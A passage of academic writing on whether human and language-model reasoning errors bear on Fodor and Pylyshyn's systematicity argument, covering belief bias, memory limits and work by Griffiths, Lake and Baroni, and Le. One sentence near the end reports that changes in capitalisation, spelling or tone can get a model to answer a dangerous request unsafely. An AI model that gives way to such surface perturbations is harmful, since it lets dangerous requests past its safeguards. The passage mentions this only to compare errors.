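People don't reason purely by form either. Many accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues report that world knowledge interferes with judgments of logical validity in both people and language models. They add that people often use heuristics where a symbolic system would follow a rule. They also report that networks trained by Lake and Baroni's method capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

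It would be unfair, then, to expect networks to be more exact than people. But this doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise, which is about what people can think, not how well they reason. Someone who accepts the argument about roses still understands it, and would also understand it if the nouns were swapped. Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguish what people know from what they manage to do with limited memory. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. If people are allowed pencil and paper, language models should be allowed to write out their reasoning or run code.

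Similar errors can also have different causes. A person might have exact symbols but a habit of accepting believable conclusions, while a network's symbols might be inexact because their content affects them. More time to think should help the person overcome the habit, but it might not make the network's symbols exact. Some of the models' errors also have no obvious human counterpart. Griffiths and colleagues note that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can get a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. In Le and colleagues' study, misleading variable names lowered the scores of small models but hardly affected the students.
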